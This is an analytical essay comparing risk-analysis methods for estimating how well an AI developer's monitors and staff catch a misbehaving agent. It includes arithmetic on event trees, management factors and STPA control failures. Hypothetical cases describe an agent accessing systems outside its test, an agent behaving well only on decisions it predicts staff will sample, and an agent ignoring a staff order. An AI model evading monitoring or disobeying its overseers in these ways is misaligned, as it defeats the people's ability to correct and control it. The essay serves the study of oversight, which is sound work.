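Accident rates from aviation or nuclear power don't transfer directly to AI developers, so an analyst who wants to account for a developer's staff has to include them in the risk model. How the model represents staff can decide the result in advance, because adding teams that appear only as barriers can only lower the risk estimate, while adding people who appear only as a source of mistakes can only raise it.

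One oil-spill study in Alaska assumed that human error causes 80 percent of the risk and technical failure 20 percent. *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix to a National Research Council review of the study, rejects this fixed split. Anyone who traces causes back far enough can blame nearly every failure on somebody's decision, and the true split varies by system. A fixed split may also count an error twice, once as a human mistake and again as the technical failure it caused.

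Three methods leave the answer open, and one example is enough to compare them. In this invented example, an AI developer is testing agents overnight, and one starts accessing systems outside the test. A monitor may raise an alert, and an on-call responder then decides whether it is serious. If the responder dismisses the alert, a second reviewer looks at it. Only a manager can stop the test.

### An event tree for the alarm

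An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened.

| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 0.9 |
| The responder takes the alarm seriously | 0.8 |
| If the responder dismisses it, the reviewer takes it seriously | 0.4 |
| Once someone takes it seriously, the manager stops the test in time | 0.9 |

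With fresh eyes, the reviewer would recognise 8 such alarms in 10. After reading a note from the responder that the activity is part of the exercise, the reviewer recognises only 4 in 10. The chance that the test stops in time is

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

so the monitor and the staff together fail 29 percent of the time.

The tree shows that only the reviewer is a backup, and only for the responder. Suppose an analyst instead treated the monitor, responder, reviewer and manager as four independent layers, with miss rates of 10, 20, 20 and 10 percent. Multiplying these would give a failure rate of 1 in 2,500, about 700 times too low. Most of that error comes from treating people who must all act as if any one of them could stop the test alone. Shared blind spots explain much less of it, since the failure rate would still be 22 percent if the reviewer's misses were independent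 of the responder's.

The Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that assessments in words generally leave out dependencies between events. AI developers' ratings of "low" and "very low" are such assessments, and readers can't tell from them which safeguards back each other up.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that methods such as event trees treat events as independent except for their immediate neighbours, leave out feedback loops, and require failures to be random, which human decisions and software faults are not. One of their examples is an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one case a separate system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery fault also cut off that system's power.

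Part of this criticism applies more to analysts' habits than to the method. An analyst can make each branch depend on everything before it, and the National Research Council appendix recommends including common causes. But an analyst can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. A tree also runs forward once and then ends. OpenAI's responders shut down a compromised service in July 2026. In a tree that ended there, the outcome would count as a success, even though the company resumed testing two days later.

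### Tracing the branches back to management

The tree doesn't explain why the responder dismisses a fifth of real alarms. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) extends the analysis to cover such causes. Its System-Action-Management approach begins with a numerical model of how the physical system fails. It then adds the individual decisions and actions that affect each failure, and finally the management factors behind those actions, such as incentives, training, policies and hiring criteria. Management's share of the risk comes out of the model, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

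The framework explains the responder's behaviour with three models of how a person forms an intention and a fourth of whether the person carries it out. A rational responder weighs the cost of stopping a valuable test against the possible harm, and will stop fewer tests if the company punishes false alarms. A responder with limited time and attention may accept the first plausible explanation, such as that hacking is normal in a hacking test. A third kind follows a fixed rule, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts. In the fourth model, a responder may decide to stop the test and then find that they lack permission.

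Suppose the company sets a release deadline. The responder now takes 60 percent of real alarms seriously instead of 80, the reviewer recognises 25 percent of dismissed ones instead of 40, and the manager stops the test in time on 70 percent of occasions instead of 90. The chance of stopping the test falls to

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) × 0.7 ≈ 0.44

and the failure rate rises from 29 to 56 percent. The AI system, the monitor and the staff are the same as before. If the deadline also leads the company to run twice as many tests, nearly four times as many dangerous situations will get past everyone.

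Analysts have used this approach in real organizations. Paté-Cornell and colleagues studied patients under anaesthesia, where about 1 operation in 10,000 led to brain damage or death. They found that ordinary distraction and incompetence contributed more to the risk than drug or alcohol abuse by anaesthetists, the concern that had prompted the study. Using a model that combines statistics with expert opinion, they estimated that formal recertification would cut the risk by 23 to 29 percent, a yearly day of simulator training by 16 percent, better supervision of trainees by 14 percent, and shorter hours by 6 percent. The simulator estimate assumes that the training works.

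According to APSF's *Risk Analysis Model Targets Anesthesia Incidents*, the same method showed that an external design review could make an offshore oil platform 20 percent less likely to fail, at a hundredth of the cost of achieving the same reduction with stronger construction. An outside evaluator at an AI developer might be similarly cost-effective, but what the evaluator is checking may change during the review, unlike a platform's design.

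A third study looked at the heat-resistant tiles on the Space Shuttle. Paté-Cornell recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk from tile failure. Tile technicians earned less than other technicians, so experienced ones kept leaving, and those who stayed worked under severe time pressure. At least one had been spitting in the glue to make it set faster, which could have weakened the bond. NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the study's map of critical tiles to plan inspections. A model of the tiles alone could have identified the critical ones, but it would not have shown that low pay contributed to the risk.

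System-Action-Management needs a numerical model of the system before it can include people. The anaesthesia study could start from a known accident rate, but nobody has one for loss of control. An analyst would have to ask experts how much a deadline affects a responder, and their answers could easily reflect what they already believed. The approach also models how managers affect staff and how staff affect the system, but not how an AI agent adapts to the staff. Paté-Cornell models terrorists and other intelligent opponents as players in a game, in which each side responds to the other, and a scheming AI system would need similar treatment.

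### Controllers instead of layers

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with John Knight, would drop the chain of layers. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a machine, gives commands, receives feedback, and relies on a mental model of what the system is doing. An accident happens when the controls don't keep the system within safe limits. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines risk by how well the controls can enforce those limits rather than by the probability that parts fail.

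This definition covers accidents in which every part works. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The definition also explains why counting layers of protection can mislead. The chemical plant at Bhopal had many protective measures, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined them, and some, including the refrigeration, were off.

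System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that goes with this model. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, draws who controls what, and looks for commands that could be unsafe. The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe command | In the alarm example |
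|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The responder closes the alert and the test continues |
| Someone gives it when it isn't needed | Staff stop so many harmless tests that engineers find ways around the stop |
| It comes at the wrong time | The manager stops the test after the agent has copied passwords |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The test restarts before anyone understands the cause |

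The last row describes OpenAI's restart in July quite well, although a model of layers would have no obvious place for it.

For each command, the analyst then asks whether the controller has the authority, information and time to act. In the alarm example, the responder has seen the evidence but can't stop the test. The manager can stop it, but knows only what the responder passes on. If the agent needs only ten minutes to do serious damage and the manager is asleep, neither person has enough time to stop it. These problems would remain even if both people were careful and well trained.

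In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to loss of control of AI. They studied a simple arrangement in which a human controller oversees a working system that contains an AI. The controller may be too slow, or may misjudge the AI's goals or abilities. A controller who knows that a shutdown is necessary may also be unwilling to order one because the business depends on the AI, powerful people have invested in it, or the controller's reputation is at stake. People may also relax a safeguard after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety.

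The framework's test case is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the agent predicts which of its decisions staff will sample and behaves well only on those. In another, staff order it to flag every message containing a certain word. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the people who check the flags, and ignores the order. Staff notice the disobedience and enforce the order, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. An event tree with a branch for "staff correct the AI" would probably have counted that correction as a success.

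The study deliberately leaves out managers, regulators, groups of interacting AI agents and people with bad intentions, so it examines the human operator much more closely than the company that employs them. STAMP can also model managers controlling staff and regulators controlling the company, and Barrett and colleagues list such structures among those still to study.

The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is promising but comes mainly from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison, STPA had found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. In 2026 Leveson wrote that scientific evaluations of the new tools were only "beginning". Barrett and colleagues didn't compare STPA with any alternative, and they note that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything.

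| Method | What it adds to the alarm example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | A failure rate, and who backs up whom | Restarts, feedback, and dependencies nobody listed |
| System-Action-Management | The deadline that weakens three branches at once | Anything experts can't quantify, and a system that adapts |
| STPA | A responder without authority and a manager without information | How likely any of it is |

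STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show by itself whether an organization lowers or raises the risk. An analyst could first use it to find ways control might fail, then put those failures into an event tree. The analyst could also use System-Action-Management to identify which probabilities in the tree would change together.

### When would the organization raise the risk?

All three methods help to estimate how often the layers fail. The sign of the organization's effect also depends on the exposure factor, here called m, by which its choices multiply the number of dangerous situations. Let q be the probability that all the layers fail to stop one of them. The comparison is with a world that has the same AI and no such layers. As long as serious harm is rare,

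risk with the organization ÷ risk without its layers = m × q

The organization lowers the risk only if m × q is below 1, so the break-even value of m is 1/q. For illustration, the table assumes three layers that each fail one time in ten and applies THERP's levels of dependence between them.

| Dependence between layers | q | Risk compared with independent layers | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|
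| Zero | 0.001 | the same | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 0.0052 | about 5 times higher | about 190 |
| High | 0.030 | about 30 times higher | about 33 |
| Complete | 0.1 | 100 times higher | 10 |

Dependence reduces the amount of extra exposure needed to cancel the organization's benefit, though it can't make the organization harmful by itself. Two analysts who agree that m is 50 will disagree about whether the organization lowers or raises risk if one believes dependence is moderate (50 × 0.0052 = 0.26) and the other believes it is high (50 × 0.030 = 1.5).

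The margin can be much smaller than any in the table. In the alarm example, where most of the steps must succeed in turn, q is 0.29 and the break-even m is about 3.5. Under the deadline, the break-even m falls to 1.8.

The formula treats m and q as separate, but more exposure can also make the layers worse. Suppose responders can properly investigate 20 dangerous situations a day and miss 3 percent of those. If 20 occur each day, an average of 0.6 get past them. If 40 occur, 20 receive no investigation and an average of 20.6 get past, so doubling the exposure produces about 34 times as many uncaught problems.

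The result also depends on what the company is compared with. If a rival would otherwise run the same AI at the same scale with no safeguards, the extra dangerous situations would occur anyway, so m is effectively 1 and the company's layers can only help. Companies sometimes defend fast development on these grounds, but the argument works only if the rival would have run the AI that way even without the company.

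### Why the exposure factor is hard to measure

Working out how much danger each agent adds is harder than counting agents. Suppose a company runs ten times as many agents, lets each work three times as long, and gives each access to twice as many systems. If these effects multiply, m is 60. If longer sessions add no danger once there are more agents with wider access, m is 20. With highly dependent layers, the organization raises the risk when m is 60 and lowers it when m is 20.

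Analysts also have to decide what counts as a dangerous situation. Paté-Cornell's tile study counted poorly bonded tiles and put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high and hired a contractor, who counted only tiles lost in flight. One tile had been lost in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it went back to about 1 in 1,000. An AI developer would face the same choice between counting every attempt to leave a test environment and counting only the successful ones, and a threefold difference could change whether the organization appears to lower or raise the risk.

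Many dangerous situations are never recorded. The anaesthesia study used anonymous reports that anaesthetists at Australian hospitals filed after operations, and the analysts estimated that 10 percent of most types of incident were reported. They treated 80 reports of a disconnected breathing tube as about 800 disconnections. If the true rate had been 5 percent, there would have been 1,600. AI developers face a further problem because they use the same monitors to catch dangerous behaviour and to count it. A company that installs a better monitor will record more dangerous situations even if its agents behave as before.

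OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the July incident give a rough idea of how large one part of m could be. The instructions and software from its coding product cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99 percent, so removing them for a test would multiply such attacks more than a hundredfold, which is above the break-even point for highly dependent layers. The company's decision to remove them counts towards m only if the stand-alone estimate assumes a model that has them.

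A developer could measure m more directly by running the same model twice in sealed environments and comparing the number of dangerous actions. One run would use a few agents with narrow permissions, and the other would copy the company's real scale, session length and access.

### Evidence that would fix the inputs

Planted faults are the most direct way to estimate q. Staff hide harmless examples of dangerous behaviour in real work and count how many get past everyone. If dependence were high, reviewers would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching all of 100 planted faults (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score would be good evidence against high dependence. A perfect score on about 570 would be equally good evidence against moderate dependence. To support the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 that independence implies, a company would need to plant about 3,000 faults and miss none. The company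 could also learn why its reviewers fail together by showing some faults to the second reviewer without the first reviewer's note.

These tests measure ordinary oversight, not resistance to deliberate evasion, so it is safer to use a good score to set a lower limit on q than an upper one.

Unannounced drills test whether anyone will stop a valuable run. A company could hold some drills in quiet weeks and others just before a release, then compare how often the manager responds. It would need about 60 drills of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent, which is more than most companies could manage. But even a single drill could show that nobody on duty has permission to stop the run.

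Paté-Cornell suggests following a warning through the organization and asking who receives it, who can block it, whether the decision-maker hears it, and how long the response takes. To judge whether a correct decision comes soon enough, the company needs to compare the time from the first sign to the stop with how quickly the danger develops. A five-hour response may be fine for an agent that slowly fills a disk and useless for one that steals passwords in minutes.

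The share of alarms that staff act on doesn't reveal how many real problems they catch. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real and staff act on 20. They might have caught nine of the real ones or only two, and the share would be 20 percent either way. To find out, someone has to review a sample of the dismissed alarms. Paté-Cornell also warns that false alarms weaken the response to later alarms, so a company that makes its monitor more sensitive may stop fewer real problems.

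Companies keep the records of planted faults, drills and alarms, and outsiders depend on what the companies release. Some response times are public, including those in OpenAI's account of the July incident. But as Paté-Cornell points out, warnings that people act on in time rarely become visible, so an average based on public cases would make responses look slower than they are.

Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether companies' policy revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. Outsiders could already run this test because the revisions are public. They would also place former employees' accounts on the same timeline to see whether those support the same conclusion.

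Anyone who runs this test will have to allow for coincidence. If rivals make a notable move about once a month, at random, about 63 percent of a company's policy revisions would fall within 30 days after one even if the company ignored its rivals. Researchers should therefore compare the real revision dates with random ones. They should also ask people who don't know the dates to judge whether each revision tightens or loosens the policy.

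The result would help an analyst decide how long to trust a measured value of m or q, but it wouldn't provide either value. For example, a q measured from last year's planted faults is probably too low for a company that has been loosening its rules whenever a rival releases a model.
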